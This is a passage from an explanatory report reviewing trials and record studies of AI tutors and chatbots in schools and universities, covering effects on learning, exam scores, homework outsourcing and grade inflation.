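Liu and colleagues don't know whether people who skipped more problems after losing the chatbot would still do so the next morning. The drop in effort would matter little to a school if it lasted ten minutes, but it would be serious if it built up over a year of homework. The same uncertainty applies to the Turkish exam scores. Students who did badly at the end of a session still had the rest of the semester to learn the topic, either from their teacher or by studying for the final. But a small loss can also grow, because a student who never quite learns fractions will find algebra harder.

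A laboratory also removes most of what competes with studying. At home, a student who finishes early can close the laptop. Contractor and Reyes say their result does not imply that widespread AI use will increase learning, because they held study time nearly constant and many students use AI to save time. Novelty may also matter. Fischer and colleagues mention a 2017 study of language tasks in which students' interest in working with an AI tutor fell sharply after they first used it.

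People may also get better or worse at using a tool over time. The Turkish experiment had four sessions, so it provides limited evidence of this. With GPT Base, the share of first messages that simply asked for the answer stayed between 25% and 36%. With GPT Tutor, the share that just pasted in the problem fell from 31% in the first session to 13% in the fourth, when the most common first message was a student's own attempt at an answer.

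## Trials of AI tutors over a term or longer

Students can also lose interest in a tutor over a school year, or never really start using it. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) describe what they believe is the largest and longest experiment with an AI tutor in public schools. It ran for two school years, from 2024 to 2026, in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students' math improved slightly, but they used the tutor so little that it probably accounts for little of the improvement.

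### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The students were behind in math and already had remedial sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, which were meant to be daily. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and practice problems. Its guided tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away. The other grades kept their usual teacher-led practice, worksheets and, in 14 schools, other practice software without a chatbot.

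Students in the Khan Academy grades practiced on the site for about 30 minutes a week. On MAP, the standardized test that Alpha School also uses, they gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than students in the other grades. The difference was about 0.08 SD in the second year, when they practiced more. These averages include students who had left the remedial sessions, often because their scores had improved, and no longer used the program. The implied gain for a student who took part for the whole second year is 0.14 SD.

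The 95% interval for the two-year average runs from just below zero to about 0.13 SD, so the true gain could be close to nothing or twice the estimate. Khan Academy also uses each student's MAP scores to choose her exercises, so the practice may fit that test unusually well. The researchers plan to add results from Tennessee's own state test, which Khan Academy does not use to choose exercises. Still, even a small gain may be worthwhile at about $15 per student per year. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 SD on average, but intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per student.

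It's hard to credit Khanmigo with the gain. In the Tennessee trial, each extra hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo found gains per hour of about 0.005 SD in the average classroom and nearly 0.009 SD in the classrooms that were best at turning practice time into mastered skills. The tutor may have contributed something, since no group in the Tennessee trial used Khan Academy without it, but the students' messages suggest it probably didn't contribute much.

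For 563 students in the second year, Oreopoulos and Low could match messages to the exercises that students were working on. Almost all of these students (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student used it on only 33% of the days she practiced, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which she made a mistake, when a tutor should be most useful. Most messages contained little mathematical thinking:

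| What students sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A bare answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A low-effort reply, such as "idk," or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

One student demanded the answer because the problem had already been marked wrong and the student saw no point in redoing it. Withholding answers may have prevented the kind of copying that GPT Base allowed in Turkey, but it also gave students who only wanted the answer little reason to open the chat.

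### Counting users and messages

According to Oreopoulos and Low, Chalkbeat reported in April 2026 that Khan Academy's leaders thought Khanmigo had been "a non-event" for most students, who often struggled to come up with questions to ask it. The organization then redesigned its site so that Khanmigo starts automatically during practice. Districts got the new version only after the trial had ended, so its effect is unknown, but the result of an earlier change isn't encouraging. When Khan Academy made the chat window open by default in late January 2026, the share of exercise sessions in which students sent a message did not detectably change.

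A company that redesigns a tutor to increase its use could easily start treating use as a stand-in for learning. Ninety-six percent of students had tried Khanmigo, and a district that counted only that might consider the program a success. Counting messages would be more informative, but students who chatted more did only slightly better in math, and that link disappeared once the researchers accounted for how many skills each student had mastered on the site.

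More messages could mean worse tutoring. Khanmigo asks many questions, and a student's reply of "48" counts as a message whether the student worked it out or guessed. A company that wanted more messages could get them by breaking each problem into ever smaller questions, which Zhang and colleagues would consider over-helping.

### Three right answers in a row

The number of skills that students mastered on Khan Academy tracked their test scores, but a companion experiment in the same county suggests that a measure like this can also rise without learning. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), more than 6,000 middle school students practiced math on a platform called NUMI for one class period and took a four-question test about a week later. Unlike the longer trial, this experiment compared students using the same practice software with and without an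 AI tutor.

About half the students, chosen by a separate random draw, had to get three questions in a row right before they could move on. Among students without AI, this rule raised the share who got three in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points. Those under the rule also completed between four and five more questions and spent almost seven more minutes on the exercise. A week later, they did no better on the test than students who had been free to move on.

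A student can get three questions right in a row without having mastered the method. Someone with a 50% chance of getting each question right has about a 51% chance of getting three in a row somewhere in ten questions. Some students may also have understood the method in class and forgotten it by the following week. The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributed, but it does show that a proxy for learning rose when learning did not, in software that had no AI.

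The AI tutor may have made it more useful to require students to get three in a row before moving on. Among students under this rule, 40.2% of those with the tutor correctly answered the test question on the first exercise they had practiced, compared with 37.0% of those without it. If the tutor made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 6 or 7 times in 100. The 3.2-point gap is small, but practicing that exercise at all had raised scores by only about four points. Among students who were free to move on, the tutor had no clear effect on test scores.

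NUMI's tutor helped students without being asked. After a first mistake, it walked them through the problem step by step, and after later mistakes it alternated between a walkthrough and the written solution. Following a mistake, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right, but took almost three minutes longer to reach their next correct answer. They also attempted fewer questions overall, so a school that judged the tutor by problems completed would think it was failing.

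Increasing use does not always increase learning. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2026 trial of a reading platform in American elementary schools, in which children had set time for the platform but used it for only minutes a week. The children used it more when the researchers assigned human tutors to encourage them, but they did not read any better. The extra minutes may have been too few to matter, or the children may have spent them clicking through the material. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, an article about a Stanford research brief, reports that human oversight also raised engagement but not achievement across evaluations of AI tutors.

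### An AI assistant at the University of Maryland

The University of Maryland's technology division built a chatbot called the Virtual Study Assistant, which answers questions using each course's materials. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that before the university gave it to all 40,000 students, Provost Jennifer King Rice asked the education researcher Jing Liu to study it. In the fall of 2025, 15 of 30 instructors were randomly assigned to add the assistant to their courses. The courses had 2,379 students and ranged from English and math to biology and social science.

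*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, found lower final grades where students had access to the assistant. Between sections of the same course, the gap was 0.37 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of only about 36% of it. Across all the courses, including pairs that were similar but not the same, the gap was 0.29 SD. That result is less certain because a gap that size would appear by chance between 5 and 10 times in 100. Homework scores, a proxy for learning that chatbots usually raise, were unchanged or lower.

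In sections of the same course, students with access to the assistant also did less on the course website. They viewed fewer pages (−0.37 SD) and were active on fewer days (−0.51 SD). Recorded participation, which includes taking quizzes, posting in discussions and handing in assignments, dropped the most (−0.90 SD). Some of the lost page views may be harmless, since a student can ask the assistant for the exam date without opening the syllabus, but asking it a question doesn't replace taking a quiz.

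In courses with the assistant, students who used it were more likely than non-users to say they asked their instructors fewer questions. About 74% of requests to the assistant were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work.

The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for first-generation students, whose parents did not go to college, as for others. If the gap is real, the harm is serious, because universities often promote AI tutors for students who can't get help at home. But the researchers found little evidence that the effects differed between other groups of students, and when researchers compare many groups, one gap may stand out by chance. The gap appeared both in the same-course comparison and across all courses, but the first is part of the second, so the two results aren't independent. Attributing the gap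 to the assistant also assumes that the assistant caused the overall loss.

### Could a chatbot that few students opened lower grades?

In *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, education professor Bartanen (2026) argues that the AI assistant probably did not lower students' performance or engagement. Only about 15% of the students with access used it, and about 40% of those used it in only one session. In most courses, almost nobody used it. Bartanen would expect so little use to have no measurable effect. The assistant also gave direct answers unless the instructor switched it to a tutor mode, and only two instructors had it in that mode at the end of the term.

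A rough calculation supports him. If the whole 0.37 SD loss fell on the 15% who used the assistant, each of them would have lost 0.37 ÷ 0.15, or about 2.5 SD, enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. For online participation, the same calculation gives a loss of 6 SD. One or two sessions with a chatbot can't cause losses that large, so if the losses are real, most of them must have come from something other than using the assistant.

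Liu, Sweet and colleagues offer an explanation of this kind. In a passage that Bartanen quotes, they write that readers must take "the broader AI environment in the university and society into account." The pseudonymous writer L O L G O P (2026) reports in *Students Got an AI Tutor Built for Their Class*, a commentary hostile to AI in schools, that grades also fell among students who never used the assistant. According to the commentary, having the assistant on the course website made AI seem expected or permitted. Students might then have done more of their coursework with ChatGPT, and that use would not appear in the assistant's records.

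This could happen, and it would count as a real effect of giving a class an official chatbot. But students in the other courses could use ChatGPT too, so the official chatbot would have had to change the habits of the students who were given it a great deal. If those students had relied on ChatGPT for much more of their homework, their homework scores should also have risen, as practice scores did in Turkey, but they didn't. The explanation also doesn't account for the drop in quizzes and discussion posts, since a student can use ChatGPT for those and still hand them in.

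Differences between instructors are a simpler explanation. The study randomly assigned 30 instructors to the two groups, so the comparison is less reliable than one might expect with 2,379 students. Some instructors grade more harshly than others or put more quizzes online. Suppose, for illustration, that instructors' average grades have a standard deviation of 0.5 on the study's scale. Two groups of 15 instructors would then differ by at least 0.29 about one time in nine, even if nobody had the assistant. Comparing sections of the same course removes some of these differences but leaves fewer instructors to average over.

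Instructors with the assistant may also have changed how they taught, for example by setting fewer online activities. That would be an effect of the program, but not of students using AI. A final grade is also not an unaided test, and if quizzes and discussion posts counted toward it, part of the loss could reflect missing work rather than weaker knowledge.

The researchers have become somewhat more cautious. The abstract of their October 2026 version, *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, gave only the 0.37 SD figure for grades and said an AI tutor "may displace" other learning activities. The abstract of the December conference version adds the weaker result for all courses and says "may reduce" instead. The new title also refers to "access" to a tutor rather than "tutoring."

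The provost and Megan Masters, who both co-wrote the paper, had reason to hope for good news, so a bias in favor of the product is unlikely to explain the result. The University of Maryland's *Participants Sought for Campus Study of AI Classroom Support* identifies Masters as an official in the division that built the assistant. The trial is good evidence that adding the assistant to course websites did not help students much, but weak evidence that it harmed them. It is neither a documented nor a plausible case of unaligned integration, because no proxy rose and nobody has shown that the instructors or the university pursued one at the expense of learning. The university tested the assistant before offering it to everyone, which few institutions do.

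### AI that teachers design or direct

In the trial behind *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, each instructor had to write a plan for using AI in a particular course before learning whether they would carry it out right away or wait a term. Simply allowing ChatGPT on homework didn't count as a plan. The trial covered 55 classes in statistics, data analysis and related subjects, with 7,200 students, between spring 2025 and spring 2026.

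For 19 classes, the instructors built an AI coach that questioned students about their reasoning, and for 18 they built a tutor for practice and exam preparation. Eight classes included role-play in which students had to get information out of AI characters. Most instructors required students to attempt problems and explain their thinking before receiving answers.

The researchers compared how each class's exam scores changed from earlier terms. Scores rose 0.32 SD more with AI than without it (interval 0.06 to 0.59). An analysis of class averages gave 0.26 SD. All these exams were in person and supervised, so they are better evidence about learning than Maryland's final grades.

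The trial still leaves room for doubt. The instructors had volunteered, knew whether they were using AI that term and supplied the exam scores themselves. The researchers excluded ten class-terms (a class in a particular term) because students might have used AI during the exams, which was sensible but not planned in advance. They also worked with Google to develop a platform on which instructors could build their tools. But the team includes Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who found that GPT Base harmed learning in Turkey, so it is not simply a group of enthusiasts.

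The researchers credit the gain to letting instructors design the AI, in contrast to tools that a university designs centrally, as in Maryland. But Maryland's instructors also had some control, since they could choose the course materials and the tutor mode. Few of them switched modes, whereas the instructors at the 19 universities spent time planning how students would use the AI. Some of the gain may come from that planning, since an instructor who adds more practice before the exam may raise scores even without a chatbot.

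Giving students permission to use AI and training in how to use it may not be enough to raise their exam scores. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* reports that in the university course Rojas studied, students who had both scored no higher on exams than a section without AI. With only two sections, the comparison could easily miss a modest benefit or harm.

Teachers also directed the use of AI in a Google trial in Sierra Leone. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor raised math scores by 0.26 SD, more than students there typically gain in a year. The strongest students gained most, so a tutor can help the average student and still widen the gap between the top and bottom of the class. Google makes the tutor and reported the result, so an independent trial would be valuable.

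### When teachers use the AI themselves

The figure for science teachers in England covered only the planning time they saved, but a trial in a chain of private schools in Turkey also followed the students. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave a randomly chosen group of teachers an AI tool for preparing lessons. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports that the trial lasted ten weeks in the spring of 2025 and involved 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students. Teachers mainly used the tool to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

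Students whose teachers had the tool became less motivated, by 0.11 standard deviations, and rated their classes as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. The decline was larger if the teacher had already been a heavy AI user. On average, students did no better or worse on externally administered standardized exams, but both exam scores and confidence fell among students of lower-performing teachers.

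The researchers identified lower-performing teachers by their students' earlier marks, so some may have been good teachers with weak classes. The loss might then have occurred because weak students most need lively lessons, rather than because their teachers misused AI. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, which probably made the difference between the groups smaller than if that group had used no AI.

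Sungu told Barshay that teachers may have been using AI as "a crutch" and that ready-made material loses the teacher's personal voice. He suspects that stronger teachers revise AI output, while weaker ones are more likely to use it unchanged. This would fit the results, but it remains a guess because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyze the materials. Teachers who had used AI heavily before the trial became more pessimistic about its effect on learning, while those who had used it less became more optimistic.

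### What separates gains from losses

None of the long trials separately tested the effects of the teacher's role, the rules for using the AI, and the activities it replaced. Comparing the trials gives some clues about these effects, but the trials also differ in their students, subjects and tests.

Teachers played an active part in the larger gains, and a study of Goblins, a math website with an AI tutor, suggests that they can also get more students to use a tool. Barshay reports that teachers in Deer Valley, Arizona, assigned the problems, and that half of the 6,000 middle school students solved at least two a week. Researchers often find that only about 5% of students use learning software as much as its makers recommend. The regular Goblins users scored 0.11 SD higher on a year-end math test than similar students who used it less or not at all. Students were not randomly assigned to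 use Goblins, however, so the regular users may simply have been more motivated. Only 6% of students used it for at least half an hour a week, a more common recommendation, which is close to the usual 5%.

The Turkish teachers' experience shows that a teacher's involvement doesn't guarantee a benefit. Whether students benefit probably depends on whether the teacher uses AI to get them to think more or to reduce his or her own teaching.

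Requiring students to use a program works better when the requirement covers the useful part. In Tennessee, schools set aside time for practice and students practiced, but they mostly didn't talk to Khanmigo, which was optional. NUMI's tutor stepped in after a mistake, so students didn't have to ask for help. Another approach is to have the AI choose the next problem. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI Works in Education When It Makes Learning Harder Not Easier* describes a trial in which students who got problems matched to their current level scored 0.15 SD higher on a handwritten final exam without AI. They spent more time on the work and made more attempts, but did not solve more problems. Older tutoring software could also choose problems this way, but many students didn't want to use it, according to The Hechinger Report.

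Requiring students to use an answer-giving chatbot could do harm, though, because it might just lead to more copying.

The effect of a tutor also depends on what students would otherwise have done with the time. In Tennessee, Khan Academy replaced other remedial work within the same sessions, and attendance was 94% in both groups, so students didn't give up any extra teaching. Fischer and colleagues likewise found no sign that a tutor displaced reading in their Berlin laboratory. In Maryland, students with access to an assistant did less of the online work their instructors had set, including quizzes and discussions. It is unclear whether the assistant was responsible, and most of these students never opened it.

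Replacing some contact between students and instructors with AI may be harmless or even useful. One instructor in the trial at 19 universities said that fewer students emailed about course logistics or came to office hours after the course started using the AI. A student who gets a deadline from a chatbot loses nothing, but one who stops going to office hours may lose the only conversation in which someone would have noticed her confusion. The trial did not separate these two effects, though exam scores rose on average across its classes.

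## Exam and grade records since chatbots arrived

In the trials of AI tutors, a school or a researcher chose the tool, but most students choose their own and use it at home, unobserved by researchers. Several research teams have looked for signs of chatbots' effects in schools' records of exam results, homework scores and course grades.

### One county in China

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 at nine schools serving a county of more than a million people in central China. The local education bureau supplied 30 months of monthly exam results from September 2022 to June 2025. The exams cover seven to nine subjects and are closed-book, so students take them unaided. The bureau also supplied scores and completion times for weekly homework, which students download and submit on a digital platform.

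In late June 2025 the bureau asked students when they had started using generative AI, after teachers told them to check the registration dates in their apps. Reported use had risen from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80%. It grew fastest from September 2024, as Chinese chatbots such as DeepSeek and Doubao improved.

The study uses difference-in-differences, with students who never used AI as the comparison group. The researchers estimated the effect separately for each month in which students started using AI, then averaged the results. Scores are scaled so that 100 is the average among students not using AI, which makes a 20-point drop equal to 20% of that average.

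Before they started, future AI users had almost the same exam scores as students who never used it, with a gap of about 0.2%, and the two groups' scores moved in parallel. Then they separated:

| Outcome | Time since starting AI | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Homework score | 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment | 6–10 months | −19 minutes, from 64 to about 45 |
| Monthly exams | 6–10 months | −20% |
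| High school entrance exam | Two years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam | Two years or more | −18% |

The loss on monthly exams was small in the first month, grew for about six months and then leveled off. Strömberg and colleagues think that students needed time to learn how to use a general chatbot to do their homework, and that gaps in their knowledge accumulated over the same period. If AI use caused these changes, this is a documented case of unaligned integration, because homework scores rose while learning, measured separately, fell.

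### Measuring homework outsourcing with a clock

The researchers had no chat logs, so they inferred homework outsourcing from completion times. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, while more than half of AI users took 20 to 50 minutes. These faster students scored very high on homework, close to what Chinese chatbots score on similar questions, but very low on exams.

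Strömberg and colleagues therefore count an AI user as outsourcing if she finishes in under 50 minutes, and as fully outsourcing if she finishes in under 45. By this definition, 58% of AI users were outsourcing and 34% were fully outsourcing. Among those who had used AI for more than five months, the shares were 81% and 50%.

A cutoff based on time alone will misjudge some students. It misses students who copy the answers and leave the page open, and it flags students who use AI for the routine parts and then work hard on the rest. It's more reliable for describing a large group than for accusing one student.

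In *Does AI help with homework but harm exam performance?* (Henkel, 2026), AI users who spent 50 to 65 minutes on an assignment did about as well on exams as non-users who spent the same time, and had higher homework scores. They made up around one in five AI users. Their exam scores before they started using AI had been about average, so they were not simply the best students. Henkel suggests that they used AI to help them with the work rather than to do it for them.

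That may be right, but the records don't show what students asked the chatbot. The comparison also favors AI more than it appears to. The average non-user spent 64 minutes, while nobody who had used AI for at least six months spent more than 65, so many of the careful AI users resemble non-users who spent less time than most. A student who used to spend 75 minutes and now spends 60 may be learning less than she did, even if she matches classmates who always spent 60.

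The lost homework time also seems too small to explain the 20% fall in exam scores. The loss was 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or 5% to 6% of the time students spent in class and on their main homework. Strömberg and colleagues offer several reasons why scores fell so much. An hour of practice may teach more than an hour of most other study, as research on retrieval practice suggests. Students who outsource their weekend homework probably outsource smaller weekday tasks too. A student who skipped last week's problems may follow less of this week's lesson. These explanations are reasonable, but the study could not test how much each one matters.

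### Who lost most

The losses on monthly exams, 6 to 10 months after students started using AI, varied a great deal:

| Group | Change in exam score |
|---|---|
| Social sciences | −27% |
| Science and math | −22% |
| English | −17% |
| Chinese | −9% |
| Grades 7–9 | −24% |
| Grades 10–12 | −17% |
| Boys | −21.6% |
| Girls | −18.4% |
| Top third on earlier exams | −24% |
| Bottom third on earlier exams | −16% |
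| Up to 1 hour of AI a week | −5% |
| 5 hours or more of AI a week | −30% |

Most experiments with AI tutors cover math, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects in which students lose most. Boys reported using AI for more hours than girls, which accounts for most of the gap between the sexes. Teachers said older students had more supervised work and used AI less freely.

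Strong students may have lost more because they had been learning more from their homework. AI narrowed the gap between strong and weak students in this county by hurting the strong ones more. In Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions with Google's tutor, the strongest students gained most.

The loss has been shrinking. Among students who had used AI for exactly five months, it fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% in June 2025. A fixed group of early users showed a similar decline, so the change doesn't come from a shift in which students use AI. Students or their teachers may be adapting. The harm to the county as a whole still grew because many more students were using AI. The researchers estimate that AI lowered the average exam score of all students, users or not, by 3.4% over the two school years to June 2024 and 9.9% by June 2025.

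A loss this large can go unnoticed because a teacher usually sees a student in only one subject, and even among students without AI, a single subject score drops this far over six months in about 4% of cases. Parents see every subject, but the decline is gradual and the homework looks excellent. Riley (2026), in *The Penalty Students Pay for Using AI*, describes teenagers as "willingly automating cognition and learning less." The exam results support the claim that they are learning less. It is less clear whether students would choose this if they knew how it affected their learning, since the Turkish students who did worse after using GPT Base did not realize it.

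### How far to trust the result

The headline loss on monthly exams is 1.4 standard deviations (SD), which would leave an average student ahead of only about 8% of the class. The figure is this large partly because the researchers average each student's scores across seven to nine subjects. Good and bad subjects partly cancel out, so students' averages lie closer together than their scores in any one subject. On the more usual single-subject scale, the losses are about half as large. In math, the loss was 0.84 SD, which would leave an average student ahead of about 20% of the class.

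That is still very large. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, by Gabriel Demombynes, compares the 1.4 SD with a gain of 0.31 SD in a leading study of AI tutoring in Nigeria. Strömberg and colleagues note that their 20% is close to the 17% loss Bastani and colleagues found in Turkey, but in standard deviations, the Chinese loss in math is more than four times as large. That loss followed months of homework rather than a single practice period, so a bigger loss is plausible, though perhaps not one this much bigger.

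Demombynes suggests that something else may have caused both the AI use and the falling scores. In parts of China, many parents move away for work and leave their children behind, and those children's grades often suffer. A child whose parents have just left might also turn to a chatbot for help. The researchers reply that scores almost never fall this far without AI. Only five students who were not using it saw their scores drop by more than 20% over six months. Since the *average* AI user's scores dropped that much, family troubles would have had to affect most users soon after they opened an account, and almost no one else. Demombynes accepts that such shocks can't fully explain the drop and thinks they probably played a very minor part.

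The students who never used AI might also have been heading for different results from the start. In the records, they were similar to the others in earlier exam scores, sex and parents' occupations. The family income records may not be accurate enough to show whether the groups were equally well off, because they put about half of the families below 500 yuan (roughly $70) a month in a county with an economic output of nearly $6,000 per person a year. More persuasively, the never-users' scores stayed flat, and the gap opened because the AI users' scores fell. The gap stayed at about 20% when the researchers also compared users with students who had not started yet.

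Teachers write the monthly exams and might make them easier if a class is struggling, so the researchers also looked at county-wide exams, in which every student in a grade answers the same questions. The loss there was about 23%. Students who never used AI did no worse in classes where many others used it, so there was no sign that users harmed their classmates' results. Henkel notes that the paper gives little insight into the quality of the exams. The entrance exams partly address this concern, because outside experts write and grade them under strict supervision.

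The starting dates are harder to verify, since students reported them in one survey, up to almost three years later. Exam scores did not begin to fall before the reported dates, as they would have if those dates were too late. Dates that were too early would make the initial decline look slower than it was.

Neither kind of error explains the data on the earliest users. The estimates for early 2023 come from students who said they had started in the fall of 2022, and the fixed group of early users reported starting that October. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, and Doubao in August 2023. The paper acknowledges that the AI systems available in September 2022 were more limited, which makes it odd that these students had the largest losses, about 25% within five months. They were a small fraction of the students, so the main result doesn't depend on them, but the apparent improvement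 since early 2023 partly does.

The evidence from the entrance exams is weaker than that from the monthly ones. Averaged over all AI users, the loss on both was only about 5% to 7%. The figures of 24% and 18% apply to students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, when few students did. Each student took the exam once, so the researchers compared long-time users with recent ones instead of tracking the same students over time. The two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, high-scoring students tended to start two or three months earlier than low-scoring ones. Still, it makes sense that the loss would grow with time, because these exams cover several years of material, and a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of it without AI.

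AI use very likely lowered exam scores in this county. The size of the loss is much less certain, and applying the estimate to other countries would be unwise before someone repeats the study elsewhere.

### Grades at three universities

University grades usually combine exams with take-home work, so they don't measure only what students can do unaided. Researchers who study grades therefore compare courses. If students are getting AI to do their assignments, grades should rise more in courses that rely on take-home work than in those that rely on supervised exams.

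Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd (2026), in *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, compared grades in two kinds of courses, using the records of about 36,000 students at a leading Israeli university. They called a course "AI-compatible" if at least 40% of the grade came from at-home coursework, at-home exams or presentations, and "AI-incompatible" if no more than 10% did. After ChatGPT's release, grades on a 100-point scale rose by 0.6 to 1.3 points more in the compatible courses than in the incompatible ones. The chance of failing fell by about 30%, and weaker students gained most.

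When the researchers matched each compatible course with a similar incompatible one, the gain in the second year after ChatGPT's release was no longer statistically significant, which makes the rise less certain.

The Israeli study also followed students into their second year to look for effects on learning. Those who had taken AI-compatible introductory courses after ChatGPT's release later scored 0.7 to 1.2 points higher in other AI-compatible courses than earlier students had. In courses without AI, they scored about half a point lower after the researchers accounted for differences between courses, but that gap was well within the range of chance. Hausman and colleagues suggest that experience with AI may leave students less prepared for unaided work, though the grades are only weak evidence of this.

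In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 grades from a large public university in Texas between 2018 and 2025. He used syllabi to measure how much of each course's work was writing or coding. The share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points, or about 30%, and the increase was larger where homework carried more weight. Chirikov takes this as a sign that AI was replacing students' work, because the gain would have less reason to depend on homework if AI had only helped them learn.

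The 13 points are the difference between a course in which every task is writing or coding and a course in which none is. Such tasks made up 24% of the work in the average course at that university, which implies a rise of about 3 points.

In Chirikov's figures, the share of C grades did not change. According to the Greek newspaper To Vima, the grades that became rarer were A-minus and B-plus. The typical student who benefited was probably a good student whose grade rose slightly. This doesn't fit well with what Chirikov told Axios in *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework* (2026): "We have a C student who is now an A student."

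Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues found much less in *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (2026). Their main analysis covers about 123,000 students at a public university in the American Midwest. They measured how much of each course's grade came from work students did out of the instructor's sight, using syllabi from 2019 to rule out any influence from the pandemic or ChatGPT.

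The pandemic makes the effect of ChatGPT hard to isolate. During it, grades in courses based entirely on unsupervised work fell by 0.06 points on the 4-point scale, compared with courses that had none. If that disruption had ended by 2023, the right comparison is with the years before the pandemic, and ChatGPT raised grades by 0.01. If the disruption continued, that 0.06 has to be added back, which gives 0.07. In general,

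effect of ChatGPT = 0.01 + 0.06 × share of the disruption that lasted

so if half of it lasted, the effect is 0.04. Only the 0.07 is statistically significant. The study rules out a rise of more than 0.11, which is just over a third of the step from a B to a B-plus.

On a common scale, the three studies are closer than their conclusions suggest:

| Study | Courses compared | Rise in average grade (4-point scale) |
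|---|---|---|
| Chirikov | All writing or coding tasks, against none | 0.12 |
| Hausman and colleagues | At least 40% AI-compatible work, against at most 10% | 0.04 to 0.10 |
| Zumel Dumlao and colleagues | All unsupervised work, against none | 0.01 to 0.07 |

The Israeli study has a range because its 100-point grades can be converted in two ways. Most of the differences between the studies could be due to chance. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues argue that these rises are still too small to count as the erosion of grades that the other researchers describe. For comparison, grades at their university were already rising by about 0.03 points a year before the pandemic.

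The study may also miss some of the courses where AI matters most, because it relies on one college's syllabus archive, which lacks large programs such as computer science and business. Most instructors upload their syllabi voluntarily, and those who do may also be quicker to redesign their assignments. However, instructors did not visibly rush to supervised exams. Unsupervised work made up about 60% of the grade in the typical student's courses when ChatGPT appeared, and between 50% and 63% afterward.

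Grades don't show what students learned, whether or not they rise. In the earlier invented example, the student's course grade stayed at 77 while her exam score fell by 10 points. The grade increases in Israel and Texas are plausible cases of unaligned integration, because the researchers had to infer the effect on learning.

### When a higher grade says less

A grade is useful to a teacher or an employer only if students who know the material get better grades than students who don't. Suppose half the students in a course understand it. Without AI, 80% of those who understand it get an A, and so do 20% of those who don't, so 80% of the students with an A understand the course. If AI raises the shares getting an A to 90% and 60%, three quarters of the class get an A, and 60% of those students understand the course.

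Grades become less informative to employers when AI raises weaker students' grades more than stronger students', or when so many students reach the top grade that it no longer separates them. If AI raised every grade by the same amount, employers could subtract the increase. The Israeli university shows signs of the first problem, and the Texas university shows signs of the second. Hausman and colleagues write that AI is "eroding the signal value of grades for employers," and they found that students' rankings became less consistent after ChatGPT's release.

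Zumel Dumlao and colleagues tested the same idea with students' scores on the SAT and ACT college admissions tests. Before the pandemic, a student with 100 more SAT points than a classmate earned a grade about 0.21 points higher. This link has since weakened, but no more in courses with a lot of unsupervised work than in others, so AI is probably not the reason. The test is indirect because it compares grades with what students could do before college. If strong students stay ahead by using AI more skillfully, grades will still rise with SAT scores, even if nobody in the class has learned much.

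The Chinese homework is the clearest case of scores becoming a worse guide to what students had learned. Higher homework scores went with higher exam scores for students without AI, but with lower exam scores for AI users whose homework was above average. Average completion time fell from 62 minutes for users with a homework score of 100 to 43 minutes for those with 120. A teacher who used homework to decide who needed help would have missed the students who needed it most.

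The share of employers using grade averages in hiring has risen from 37% in 2023 to 42% now, according to National Association of Colleges and Employers figures quoted in the blog The Dangerous Economist (2026). Chirikov has called for universities to review their degrees for exposure to AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation much higher in ‘AI-exposed’ degrees* (2026).

### What records and trials can each show

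The Chinese records cover years of ordinary homework in nine subjects, done with whatever chatbots the students preferred, which is far more than any trial has covered. They also show how students behave when they can choose their tools. Strömberg and colleagues note that AI tutoring tools already exist in China, often at little or no cost, but most students in the county used general chatbots instead. GPT Tutor did no measurable harm in Turkey, but students there could not switch to GPT Base during practice.

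Trials are much better than observational studies at establishing causes. In Turkey, the researchers decided which classes got which chatbot, so they didn't have to consider whether a parent had left home or rely on students to remember the right month. They could also compare two versions of the same tool. The Chinese study can't separate the effect of a chatbot that gives answers from the effect of students choosing to ask for them.

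Strömberg and colleagues suggest telling students about the long-run harm of outsourcing their work, giving more weight to supervised exams, and having parents and teachers monitor the time spent on homework rather than the score. But time spent was a good indicator partly because students had no reason to fake it. If teachers start checking it, students can paste in the answers and leave the page open for an hour.

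Supervised homework would be harder to fake, but the researchers warn that more time may not help students who don't know how to learn with AI. A district with records like these could test this by randomly choosing some classes to do their homework in supervised study periods, half of them with AI and half without. The monthly exams would show within a term or two how much of the loss students could recover.

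## What chat logs and surveys show about dependence

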